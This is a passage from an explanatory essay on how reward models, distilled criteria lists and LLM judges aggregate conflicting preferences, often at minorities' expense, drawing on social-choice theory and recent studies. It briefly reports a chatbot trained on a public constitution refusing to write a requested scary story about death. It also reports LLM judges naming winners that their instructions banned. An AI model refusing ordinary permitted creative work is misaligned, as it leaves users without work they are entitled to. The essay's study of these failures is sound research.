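This failure comes from estimating one set of weights from conflicting choices. Averaging the raters' own weights can't cause it, because if every rater's weights give the same answer the higher score, the average weights do too. Ge and colleagues show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

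Neither axiom protects minorities. Pareto optimality only rules out results that are worse for everyone, and pairwise majority consistency can work against a minority. If 70% of raters share one ranking and 30% share another, a rule that satisfies the second axiom must adopt the majority's ranking in full. Ge and colleagues design a rule that satisfies both axioms, so it would resolve every dispute in the majority's favor. Under the assumptions of Feffer and colleagues, plain averaging would resolve up to 30% of the disputes in the minority's favor.

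### How much benefit can the comparisons hide?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons at least gives users a high average benefit. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, a number they call its utility. Distortion measures how far a method can fall short in the worst case:

distortion = largest possible value of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility the method achieves)

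A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can achieve as little as half of what is possible.

In the model, a user with utilities u(A) and u(B) chooses A with probability σ(η(u(A) − u(B))), where η describes how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At η = 5, someone for whom A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 chooses A 99% of the time. Someone who values A only 0.3 more than B chooses it 82% of the time. The second person's preference is less than a third as strong, but the two people choose A at fairly similar rates.

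Averaging comparisons can hide how strongly a minority prefers a reply. Suppose that for 70% of users the secular reply is worth 0.3 and the religious reply is worth 0, while for the other 30% the religious reply is worth 1 and the secular reply is worth 0. The religious reply has the higher average utility, 0.30 compared with 0.21, but at η = 5 the secular reply wins about 57% of comparisons, so a reward model scores it higher.

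Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. Whatever the method, its distortion is at least:

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

At η = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has weaker guarantees. Without the penalty for drifting from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, its distortion grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η². With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with η, or even have no upper limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs of answers.

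An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, up to small terms. Instead of scoring each answer, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the method without a drift penalty always chooses that answer, even though a mix could help minorities by including answers for different people. It would choose the secular reply both in the example above and in the earlier one where the Borda count favoured the gentle mention of faith.

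Low distortion is therefore a poor measure of how well a method treats minorities. If 70% of users get a utility of 1 from the secular reply and 0 from the religious one, and the other 30% get the reverse, the highest possible average is 0.7. A chatbot achieves it by always giving the secular reply, which gives the minority a utility of 0. Gölz and colleagues call a high average a "minimal requirement" for pluralistic alignment. A guarantee for each group would be more relevant, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies such guarantees.

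The bounds also describe the worst case, so they do not show that real chatbots serve people this badly. Real users may have less extreme preferences than the ones in the proofs.

### Voting on one criterion at a time

A developer could avoid weights altogether by asking people to vote on each criterion separately and keeping those that win a majority. This can overrule most of the voters on most of the criteria, a problem known as Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose five voters consider three criteria:

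| Voter | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Votes overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| B | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| C | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | 6 of 15 |

Every criterion passes by majority vote, but three of the five voters, A, B and C, each voted against two of the three criteria. If the voters had to choose between the complete list and no list, these three would therefore choose no list, and the complete list would lose by 3 to 2.

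Having no list would overrule nine votes instead of six, including every vote by D and E. Voting on each criterion separately keeps the total number of overruled votes as low as possible, but it doesn't control whose votes they are. If a developer published only the three results, readers couldn't tell that most voters were unhappy with the list as a whole.

The paradox can occur only when votes are fairly close. For more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the criteria, more than a quarter of all votes must be on the losing side. It therefore cannot happen if the winning sides average at least 75% of the vote. A list of very popular criteria avoids the paradox, but the same small minority could still lose every time.

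### The case for counting strength of preference

A developer who sets one default for everyone has to aggregate preferences somehow. Ambuehl and Bernheim likewise note that groups in general cannot stop making collective decisions just because every rule violates some axiom. The realistic alternative to the Borda count may be majority rule, which can be worse for a minority with strong preferences.

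The Borda count treats a low rank as a sign of strong dislike, so it gives some weight to intensity even though nobody reports it directly. Ambuehl and Bernheim argue that institutions that tend to produce Borda outcomes protect minorities better than those that follow the majority's preference between each pair of options. The protection is stronger under rules that give second place more than half the credit of first place. In the example of the three replies, if the minority shrinks from 40% to 30%, the secular reply has the highest Borda count. If first place were worth 1 point and second place 0.6 instead of 0.5, the gentle mention would win again, with 0.72 points per rater against 0.70.

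Many people seem to favour such compromises when they decide for others. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Bernheim, participants saw how five people ranked several options and then chose one option for all five. The decisions were real and concerned the allocation of work tasks or a donation to a Swiss political party. More than 60% of participants chose as if they followed a rule that favoured compromise even more than the Borda count does. Few followed majority rule. The researchers found similar patterns in the general populations of the United States and Sweden, where the decisions concerned charitable donations.

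This is a good reply to the claim that any departure from majority rule is a defect. It is less reassuring about reward models, because the participants saw complete rankings from everyone affected, while a reward model learns from scattered comparisons. Ranks also show strength of preference only imperfectly. A rater might put an answer last because it is offensive, or because it is slightly less well written than the others.

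### Separating averaging from shortness

A list of criteria can fail a minority because it is too short or because it applies one set of weights to everyone. The example of the grieving user can separate these causes. Assume again that the differences between replies are equally likely to point in any direction. If the list has room for only one criterion, practicality is the better one because it matches more of the raters' choices overall. The table shows how often each version of the list matches each group's choices.

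| List | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality only | 87% | 58% |
| Both criteria, average weights | 91% | 80% |
| Both criteria, each group's own weights | 100% | 100% |

Adding the missing criterion raises the minority's agreement by 22 points. The remaining 20 points are lost because the weights are averaged, and adding more criteria would not recover them. Using separate weights for each group would avoid this loss, even with only two criteria.

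Developers could run a similar test on real preference data by adding the criteria that matter to a particular group and measuring how much reconstruction accuracy improves for that group. If accuracy were still much lower than with the group's own weights, adding more criteria would probably not help.

The results about averaging apply most directly to reward models and to rubrics that give each criterion a numerical weight. A plain list of criteria, such as one from Inverse Constitutional AI, has no weights, so it discards the raters' priorities instead of averaging them.

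## Does one list mean the same thing to every judge?

Whoever or whatever applies a list of criteria has to decide which ones are relevant to a pair of answers, what each one means there, and which should prevail when they conflict. A minority's criterion can therefore remain on the list after distillation and still have no effect, because the judge may consider it irrelevant, interpret it in a way the minority didn't intend, or give priority to another criterion.

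### Three jobs behind one verdict

Clifford and colleagues divide the work among three roles. A discoverer proposes the criteria. For each pair of answers, an annotator records the vote of every criterion that applies. An executor then turns the list or the votes into a single choice. The executor is easy to overlook because it is usually a language model that receives the whole list and returns only a verdict.

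To see how much the executor matters, the researchers kept the criteria fixed and changed only how they were combined. They compared an LLM judge, a simple majority vote among the criteria, and a priority vote, in which the applicable criterion with the best record on the training data decided alone, using three datasets and six models. The table shows how often two procedures made the same choice, first with criteria from the original Inverse Constitutional AI method and then with the rewritten criteria of ICAI+.

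| Procedures compared | Original criteria | Refined criteria |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| LLM judge and priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |

The choice of procedure could decide which reply to the grieving user wins. Suppose "draw on the user's faith" favours the religious reply, while "be practical" and "avoid assumptions about the user" favour the secular one. A majority vote picks the secular reply by two to one, but a priority vote picks the religious reply if the faith criterion has the best record of the three. An LLM judge could pick either reply.

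A priority vote could therefore protect a rare criterion with only a small loss of accuracy. With refined criteria, it reproduced 62.5% of new human choices, against 64.6% for the majority vote and 65.5% for the LLM judge. But a rare criterion can do well in training by luck, and a priority vote would let it overrule better-tested ones. In one AlpacaEval run, the median criterion applied to about two of the 520 training comparisons. On average, the criteria were right 88% of the time in training but 59% of the time on new comparisons.

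The LLM judge was about four points more accurate than the majority vote with the original criteria, but only one point more accurate with the refined ones. Clifford and colleagues infer that the judge had been making up for a poor list by adding missing criteria and settling conflicts with "its own background preferences". This can improve accuracy, but some of that accuracy then comes from the judge rather than the list.

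It also puts minorities at risk. Zhang and colleagues collected chatbot answers that leaned towards secular values. A judge with the same leaning would tend to settle questions the list leaves open against devout raters. Clifford and colleagues did not test which values their judges favoured on such questions.

### Choosing a winner without a rule

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges invent priorities. They gave six open-weight language models a table showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The models were allowed to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the criteria conflicted, they had to reply that the result was undetermined. The instructions prohibited choosing an answer because it won on more criteria.

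All six models handled every clear win and every tie correctly, yet they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers, and only about a quarter stayed the same when the researchers swapped the labels. All 577 choices that stayed the same favored the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had banned deciding that way.

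Counting criteria is not neutral between groups, because when the filter has favoured the majority's criteria, a minority's criterion will often be outnumbered several to one.

Models that reason step by step before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But better reasoning cannot recover a priority that nobody has stated. When Pan and colleagues supplied real answers without specifying how to settle the trade-off, in about 30% of 400 conflicts OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the priority behind its choice.

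Even when a judge scores each criterion separately, its overall verdict may not follow from those scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of variation in judges' overall verdicts explained by their own criterion scores ranged from 74% for GPT-4o-mini to 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of the unexplained variation may be random, but a reader would learn little from DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores about why an answer won.

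### The same criterion, read differently

Judges can also disagree about what a single criterion means, even when no criteria conflict. Clifford and colleagues took ten criteria from each of their six models and had all six models apply them.

| | Two different models | One model run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on whether a criterion applies | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Agree on which answer it favours | 72.2% | 80.5% |

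Most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same model, because a single model gives conflicting verdicts about a fifth of the time. Using different models adds about eight percentage points of disagreement. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the others on about 66% of verdicts, while the other five agreed with one another on about 75%. Stronger models may therefore interpret criteria more similarly.

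People differ at least as much when they apply criteria. Pan and colleagues used 2,707 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which raters judge answers on separate criteria and also give an overall verdict. When the researchers applied their strict rule to a rater's own judgments on the criteria, the result contradicted that rater's overall verdict 0.6% of the time. When they applied the same rule to other raters' average judgments of the same comparisons on the same criteria, the result contradicted the verdict 28.8% of the time. Part of the gap is carelessness, and a person who gives an overall verdict may adjust the other scores to match it. Still, a shared list and a shared rule do not guarantee a verdict that a particular person would accept.

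Some of these differences are stable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), examiners and LLM judges marked Thai bar-exam essays. On three answers that the marking rules did not clearly cover, one examiner always marked strictly, two always marked generously, and three LLM judges always fell in between. The examiners and LLM judges all agreed about what the candidates had left out, but not about what mark the omission deserved. How accurate the LLM judges look therefore depends on which examiner's reading counts as correct.

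Judges can agree and still misread a criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that every LLM judge it tested erred in the same direction when the meaning of a score depended on the raters' habits or on the population they had in mind. For example, raters may call an English learner's essay "good" because they are comparing it with other learners' essays. A judge given only the text of the criterion lacks that context. The shared error might also come from similar training or a tendency to avoid top marks, and the data could not separate these causes.

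### What counts as respectful

*We Politely Insist* (2025), a study of the Persian custom of taarof, shows how much two readings of a word can differ. In one scenario, a woman at a cinema in Iran offers to buy the popcorn because her friend paid last time. Etiquette requires the friend to insist on paying, even after a refusal. Meta's Llama 3, playing the friend, instead suggested splitting the bill. Under taarof, a cleaner should also hesitate before taking a tip.

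A list might include "prefer the more respectful reply," and a user might ask how to answer a friend who offers to pay. One reply accepts with thanks, and the other declines and insists on paying. Raters who follow taarof, a Persian code of politeness, choose the second. Raters who think it respectful to take people at their word choose the first. If 12 of 100 raters follow taarof and the judge uses the other reading, its accuracy is 88% overall and 0% for those 12.

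All 100 raters could sincerely vote to keep "respectful" on the list even if they understood it differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that vague wording helps legislators agree in the same way, because each side can support a law while expecting its own reading to prevail. Legal systems then limit the possible readings through precedent, appeals and records of how the law came about. The paper argues that developers who train models on written principles have no comparable safeguards.

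### Testing judges across cultures

Three experiments compared LLM judges with people from particular cultures. None used a distilled list of criteria, but they show how well LLM judges can stand in for people whose standards they may not share.

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, generated 199 illustrated stories about living with type 2 diabetes, set in five African communities. Nineteen people from those communities scored how well the stories fitted their own culture, from 0 to 100. Five language models that can process images scored the same stories using the same written scale. In the table, agreement among the human raters has a maximum of 1, and a correlation of 1 would mean that a judge's scores rose and fell exactly in line with the human raters' scores.

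| Community | Human raters | Agreement among raters | Judges' correlation with raters | Judges' average score compared with raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

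The Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of 24.5, while the judges scored them in the 60s. A developer who tested only on the Luo stories would miss this gap and conclude that the judges were excellent. The Xichangana raters complained that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian and that the stories lacked recognisable local details. One also objected to a character who wore a hat in a hospital, which is disrespectful there.

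A judge that overrates every Xichangana story by the same 40 points can still pick the better of two, but the error matters when a developer uses the score to decide whether a story is good enough to publish. When the correlation is weak, as with the AmaXhosa stories, the judge often picks the worse story.

The AmaXhosa result needs caution because it comes from only two raters. Random differences between them probably explain some of the weak correlation, but not most of it. Ochieng and colleagues estimate the reliability of the pair's average score at 0.77, so a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of about 0.88 (the square root of 0.77). The Xichangana result is harder to interpret. Those stories were in Portuguese while the rest were in English, and the raters agreed more that the stories were all poor than on which ones were better.

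In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied taste instead of authenticity. They created 626 images of food, clothing and buildings, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones, and asked questions such as how good a dish looks. Five raters from each culture answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were consistent within each group but slightly negatively correlated between the two groups (−0.12).

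The six judges' ratings were closer to the American raters' on American images (an average error of 0.87 points, against 1.10 for the Chinese raters) and much closer to the Chinese raters' on Chinese images (0.94 against 1.83), so they did not simply favour American taste. Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the judges rarely giving low scores. On the 213 images that the American group rated 2 or below, only 10% to 24% of the judges' ratings were that low. The judges' ratings therefore tended to be closer to those of whichever group liked the image.

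If this reluctance to give low scores carries over to text, judges would understate the objections of any minority that uses its criterion mainly to reject answers. For example, a devout rater may care more about avoiding mockery of religion than about including religious content.

Telling the judges to answer as an American helped somewhat. The most effective instructions raised the share of low ratings on those 213 images to between 22% and 27%. Showing them five images with ratings from one of the groups did not help. The country where a model was developed made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

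Lee and colleagues chose many of the images because they expected the two groups to disagree about them, so the negative correlation does not measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. The ten raters were aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures. The images were AI-generated, although a smaller test with 60 real photographs found a similar pattern.

The third experiment tested whether judges notice what local readers find wrong. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. Two language models also marked errors, and 7,470 remained after people checked them all. One Indonesian story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

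No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. Across the full set, the six best judges caught 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases where essential cultural context was missing. A criterion such as "be culturally appropriate" could therefore work for factual mistakes but fail for missing context.

In the dataset, an error counted only if everyone who checked it agreed. This makes the errors more credible but leaves out those that only some members of a culture would recognise. Judges also lost marks for flagging such errors. Many of the native speakers came from universities, so older and less educated readers might have marked different passages.

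### Does more precise wording help?

More precise criteria make judges more consistent in some ways. He et al. found that rewriting ambiguous rules and adding instructions for interpreting them each made a panel of language models agree significantly more often about whether 5,000 real chatbot conversations complied with the rules. In *JuICE*, giving one judge definitions and examples of each kind of error helped it find 39% of the errors, up from 34%. But the judge also raised more false alarms, so its overall score barely improved.

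The rewritten criteria in ICAI+ narrowed the gap between the LLM judge and the majority vote, but agreement between models on which answer a criterion favoured rose only slightly, from 72.2% to 73.0%. Agreement on whether a criterion applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, largely because of the weakest model. Judges also have to interpret the exceptions in the rewritten criteria, for example by deciding how much detail is excessive under "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy."

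Specific criteria may also apply to fewer cases. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared lists from several methods, including its own. The third column shows the average share of a list's criteria that applied to a prompt in one of the paper's datasets. The fourth shows how much three judge models agreed, where 1 means always and 0 means no more than by chance.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Share that applied to a prompt | Agreement between judges | Human choices reproduced |
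|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 63% | 0.56 | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 0.32 | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, first version | 20 | 58% | 0.53 | 65.0% |

On average, less than one of the Auto-Rubric list's 20 criteria (3%) applied to each prompt, so a judge using the list often had no relevant criterion to follow. It still reproduced human choices slightly more often than a judge using one of the other lists, which suggests that it relied heavily on its own preferences. The broad headings that Xie and colleagues tested applied far more often. The PReMISE list shows that 20 criteria can apply widely, so length alone does not make a list narrow. These methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of precision.

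For the 12 raters who follow taarof, a useful criterion would be something like "if a friend who observes taarof offers to pay, prefer a reply that declines at first". Judges would have little room to misread it, though they would still have to work out from the prompt whether the friend observes the custom. But it would apply to so few comparisons that even the 2% floor in ICAI+ would probably remove it.

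A developer could instead define "respectful" for everybody as taking people at their word. Judges would then agree more often, and the 12 raters would lose more consistently. But the raters could see the reason in the list and object to it, which they cannot do while the definition is only implicit in the judge's verdicts.

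## What happened when public input was distilled into principles?

Developers can draw up a list of criteria from what people say they want, instead of guessing at it from the choices people make. Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers at Duke University have used such statements in four projects published since 2023. The participants agreed on a great deal, and the finished lists mostly contain what they agreed on. When people wanted opposite things, the list often included neither. None of the four projects measured whether a minority then got worse answers.

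### A vote with a veto for each group

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to write principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside organisation. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let the researchers balance it by race. They also screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because trials without this filter attracted more spam.

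Participants voted on Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 were left.

Polis then grouped the participants by how they had voted. It used principal component analysis to place each person on a two-dimensional map of opinion, and k-means clustering to divide the map. This produced two opinion groups, A and B. Huang and colleagues scored every statement by its "group-aware consensus":

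consensus = P(agree, given Group A) × P(agree, given Group B)

The researchers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest accepted score was 0.723. Three people then merged similar statements by hand, which left 75 principles.

Neither probability can be higher than 1, so a statement needed at least 72.3% of each group to agree with it. Suppose Group A makes up 80% of the participants and 95% of its members agree with a statement, but only 40% of Group B do. Overall support is 84%, which would easily win a simple majority vote, but the consensus score is only 0.38, so the statement fails.

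This lets either group block a principle, which is good protection against having one imposed by a larger group. But neither group can add a principle alone, because a statement also scores 0.38 if 95% of Group B and 40% of Group A support it.

The veto is also limited to groups that the clustering finds. Suppose Polis divides the same 100 invented raters, 12 of them devout, into two groups of 50, and all 12 devout raters reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement passes whether the devout raters are all in one group, for a score of 1.00 × 0.76 = 0.76, or evenly split between the two, for a score of 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77.

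Losing minorities of about this size may have been common. Huang and colleagues found a gap of 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed on the median statement, so at most one voter in eight was on the losing side. They suggest that this low polarisation could help public participation "transcend partisan divides", which is a fair reading for most individual statements. But they measured polarisation separately for each statement, so their results don't show whether the same people lost every time.

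### Were Group B's values left out?

The legal scholar Caputo criticises the result more sharply in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). He argues that the public constitution came from a majoritarian process that left minority views aside, and notes that it did not include Group B's values. He cites strong disagreements between the groups, for example over whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

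The first part of this criticism does not apply to the paper's rule, because a majority could not add a principle that the other group mostly rejected. The second part is half right. Group B's distinctive values did drop out, but so did Group A's wherever the groups lacked consensus. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements left off the final list for this reason, one putting the common good above individual preferences or rights and the other putting personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

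Caputo argues more convincingly that one list governs the model even for users who reject some of its principles. Leaving a dispute off the list does not make the model impartial on it, because the model still has to answer questions that depend on it. Huang and colleagues found that their models' opinions matched those of liberal Americans more closely than those of conservatives, and that the public constitution did not measurably change this. If the model's existing leaning shapes its answers on whatever the list leaves out, omissions disadvantage conservatives more than liberals.

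Who can vote matters as much as the voting rule. Four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's own constitution required the judge to avoid offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers included respect for non-Western perspectives among their starting statements, but the public constitution contains no such principle. It does include a general one about accepting people of all races, religions and economic backgrounds. People outside the United States could not vote, so the users the lost principles were meant to protect had no say.

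Public input can also add protection for a minority if enough other people support it. The American participants endorsed a principle that Anthropic's list lacked, about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions to see what difference the public list made. The models scored about equally on general knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them equally helpful. The model trained on the public list relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test. But its opinions matched those of every political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. Many people may want a chatbot to do that, so the lower match doesn't prove that the model served them worse.

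A more direct test would have been to ask members of Groups A and B to use both models and say which served them better. The researchers didn't do this, and they chose not to break down their results by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

The researchers found that a principle can have effects its supporters may not have intended. Under one principle in the public constitution, the judge should prefer the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. Participants who wanted a chatbot that didn't frighten people may not have been thinking of fiction. They had voted on general statements without seeing examples of how each would change the model's answers.

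### Asking about answers instead

OpenAI's first survey of this kind, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), started by having about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where the best answer may depend on a person's values. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

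The company had a language model rank the same answers by applying its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the ranker's 80% agreement with the participants may come from its earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Model Spec. The 80% is also an average, so the ranker could have agreed much less often with a particular group.

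OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a language model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher could notice subtler points, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not read the responses of a much larger public.

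Company staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Participants did not get to check the final wording.

In this project, OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and mainly left their disagreements for future research. It acknowledged that these disagreements reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggested that later work could define several defaults for people with different values. A minority's preference could therefore appear in the published data without affecting the Model Spec.

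### From fifteen criteria to four

The same survey provided the closest thing to a direct test of distillation. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the criteria that participants had rated and written to publish a full list and a short list for each prompt, so readers can see what was left out of the short list.

After ranking the four answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Language models then removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant, self-contradictory or too subjective to apply. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

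To make the short list, Hitzig and colleagues first reworded every criterion as an instruction. For example, participants disliked "the answer hints that poorer people are lazy", so it became an instruction not to imply this. The researchers then merged criteria with the same meaning and kept up to four with the highest average ratings, as long as they were compatible and did not repeat one another. Language models did much of this work, and people reviewed it. About 95% of prompts ended up with four criteria, and the rest with two or three.

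This procedure doesn't penalise rare topics, because each prompt has its own list. It doesn't simply count supporters either. Only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so its average rating is that person's own. One enthusiast's 10 therefore counts for more than an average of 8 from 16 people, unless the merging step corrects for this. For the full list, the researchers multiply the average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a single 10 has the same weight as an average of 5 from 16 people.

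This gives weight to views that only one person raised. But if one person asks for religious context, the data don't show whether the others would have welcomed it, opposed it or not cared. Some prompts may also have had no input from small groups. About 17 people contributed to each prompt, so if the researchers assigned prompts at random, a group making up 3% of participants would have had no member contributing to about 60% of prompts.

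Hitzig and colleagues say that the short lists often reflect "the biases of dominant perspectives" among their participants. One of their examples is a user's question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list has 13 criteria. The table paraphrases the main ones, which all had positive average ratings.

| Criterion in the full list | In the short list? |
|---|---|
| Keep a neutral, culturally respectful tone | Yes |
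| Give economic advantages backed by evidence | Yes |
| Discuss the effects on gender equality | Yes |
| Use simple analogies | Yes |
| Point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | Only under gender equality |
| Explain the reasons for local practices and gender roles | No |
| Include Islamic context that explains why people accept polygyny | No |
| Keep to economics, with no moral or religious commentary unless asked | No |

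Hitzig and colleagues point out that the request for Islamic context conflicts with the request to avoid religious commentary, and neither criterion reached the short list. Yet gender equality stayed, even though discussing it conflicts with the request to keep to economics. The short list therefore includes an addition that many readers in rich, secular countries would expect, and omits two that would explain the practice from the point of view of people who live with it.

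The omission can change which answer scores highest. Under the short list, every criterion counts equally. An answer with the right tone, good evidence, simple analogies and a discussion of gender equality scores four out of four. An answer that meets the first three criteria but explains the Islamic context instead of gender equality scores three. Two answers that differ only in whether they explain the Islamic context get the same score.

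This is a clear example of distillation discarding a culturally specific criterion. It is weaker evidence that a minority lost something it valued, because the post does not report who asked for Islamic context or how strongly they felt about it. The request could have come from a Muslim participant, or from a secular one who thought the economics made no sense without the religion.

A second example comes closer to a conflict between groups. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list favours an answer that affirms same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones, but also one that is neutral in tone and avoids personal opinions. Many religiously conservative parents would hardly call the affirmation neutral, and would think it contradicts the beliefs they want help explaining. But a gay child is also a member of a minority, and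 might be hurt by an answer without it. Deciding whether these criteria are compatible therefore requires a moral judgment, although in the method this counts as a consistency check.

In a third example, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which are hard to combine. The short list contains neither, although it includes an instruction to challenge sexist stereotypes. As with the Senegalese example, removing conflicts also removed the question of how far the answer should moralise, on which participants seem to have disagreed.

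### What agreement with the crowd cannot reveal

Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the lists could predict people's rankings of new answers. They brought back 685 of the original participants, who judged only prompts they had seen before, and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. The test covered 140 prompts. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the full list's criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful.

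| Comparison with people's rankings | Full list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the crowd's combined ranking | 75% | 76% |
| Agreement with individual participants | just over 60% | just over 60% |

The short list did as well as the full one, and about 90% of pairs of answers ranked the same way under both lists. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the short list preserves most of the signal in the full list, at least for these answers. If the goal is to predict the crowd's combined ranking, four criteria seem to work as well as about 15.

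But testing a list of criteria against a combined ranking cannot reveal a minority's loss, because combining the rankings has already removed the minority's disagreement. Suppose 88 raters prefer a secular reply to a grieving user, then a gentle mention of faith, then a prayer, while 12 devout raters prefer the reverse order. Hitzig and colleagues combine rankings by averaging each answer's position, which gives 1.24 for the secular reply, 2.00 for the gentle mention and 2.76 for the prayer. The combined ranking is therefore the same as the majority's. The table compares two lists of criteria, which produce different orders.

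| Order produced by the list | Match with combined ranking | Match with the 88 | Match with the 12 | Match with all individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular reply, gentle mention, prayer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Gentle mention, secular reply, prayer | 67% | 67% | 33% | 63% |

The first list gets a perfect score although it contradicts the devout raters on every pair. The second includes a concession to them and scores lower, so a developer who chose lists by this measure would remove the concession.

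Agreement with individuals is more informative because it counts every devout rater, but like any pooled accuracy figure, it can be high even when the list serves a minority badly. The gap between 60% and 75% does at least show that predicting the crowd is much easier than predicting its members.

The choice of answers made a minority's loss even harder to detect. All three were variations on the answer the crowd had ranked highest, so a devout rater who had preferred a very different one in the original survey would not have seen it again.

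The original survey offered a wider choice of answers, because the researchers had generated them to represent different points of view. On those answers, the full list agreed with the combined ranking on 61% of pairs and the short list on 58%. This small advantage for the full list suggests that compression may discard something useful when answers differ in values. The evidence is weak, because participants had seen these answers before they wrote the criteria, and the three-point difference may be due to chance.

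Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups when people disagree, but they give none by country or demographic group. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown since. It should be possible, because OpenAI released the ratings with each participant's country, age, gender and education. Researchers could check whether the short list predicts some countries' rankings less well than the full list does. The released data doesn't include religion, so it would be less useful for studying devout raters.

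The 685 returning participants would allow an even better test, because many had written criteria for the same prompts. If the short lists lose something people care about, they should predict rankings less well for participants whose own criterion was dropped than for those whose criterion was kept. The difference should be smaller for the full list. This test would reveal losses among people who share no demographic label.

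### Adding people's reasons and values

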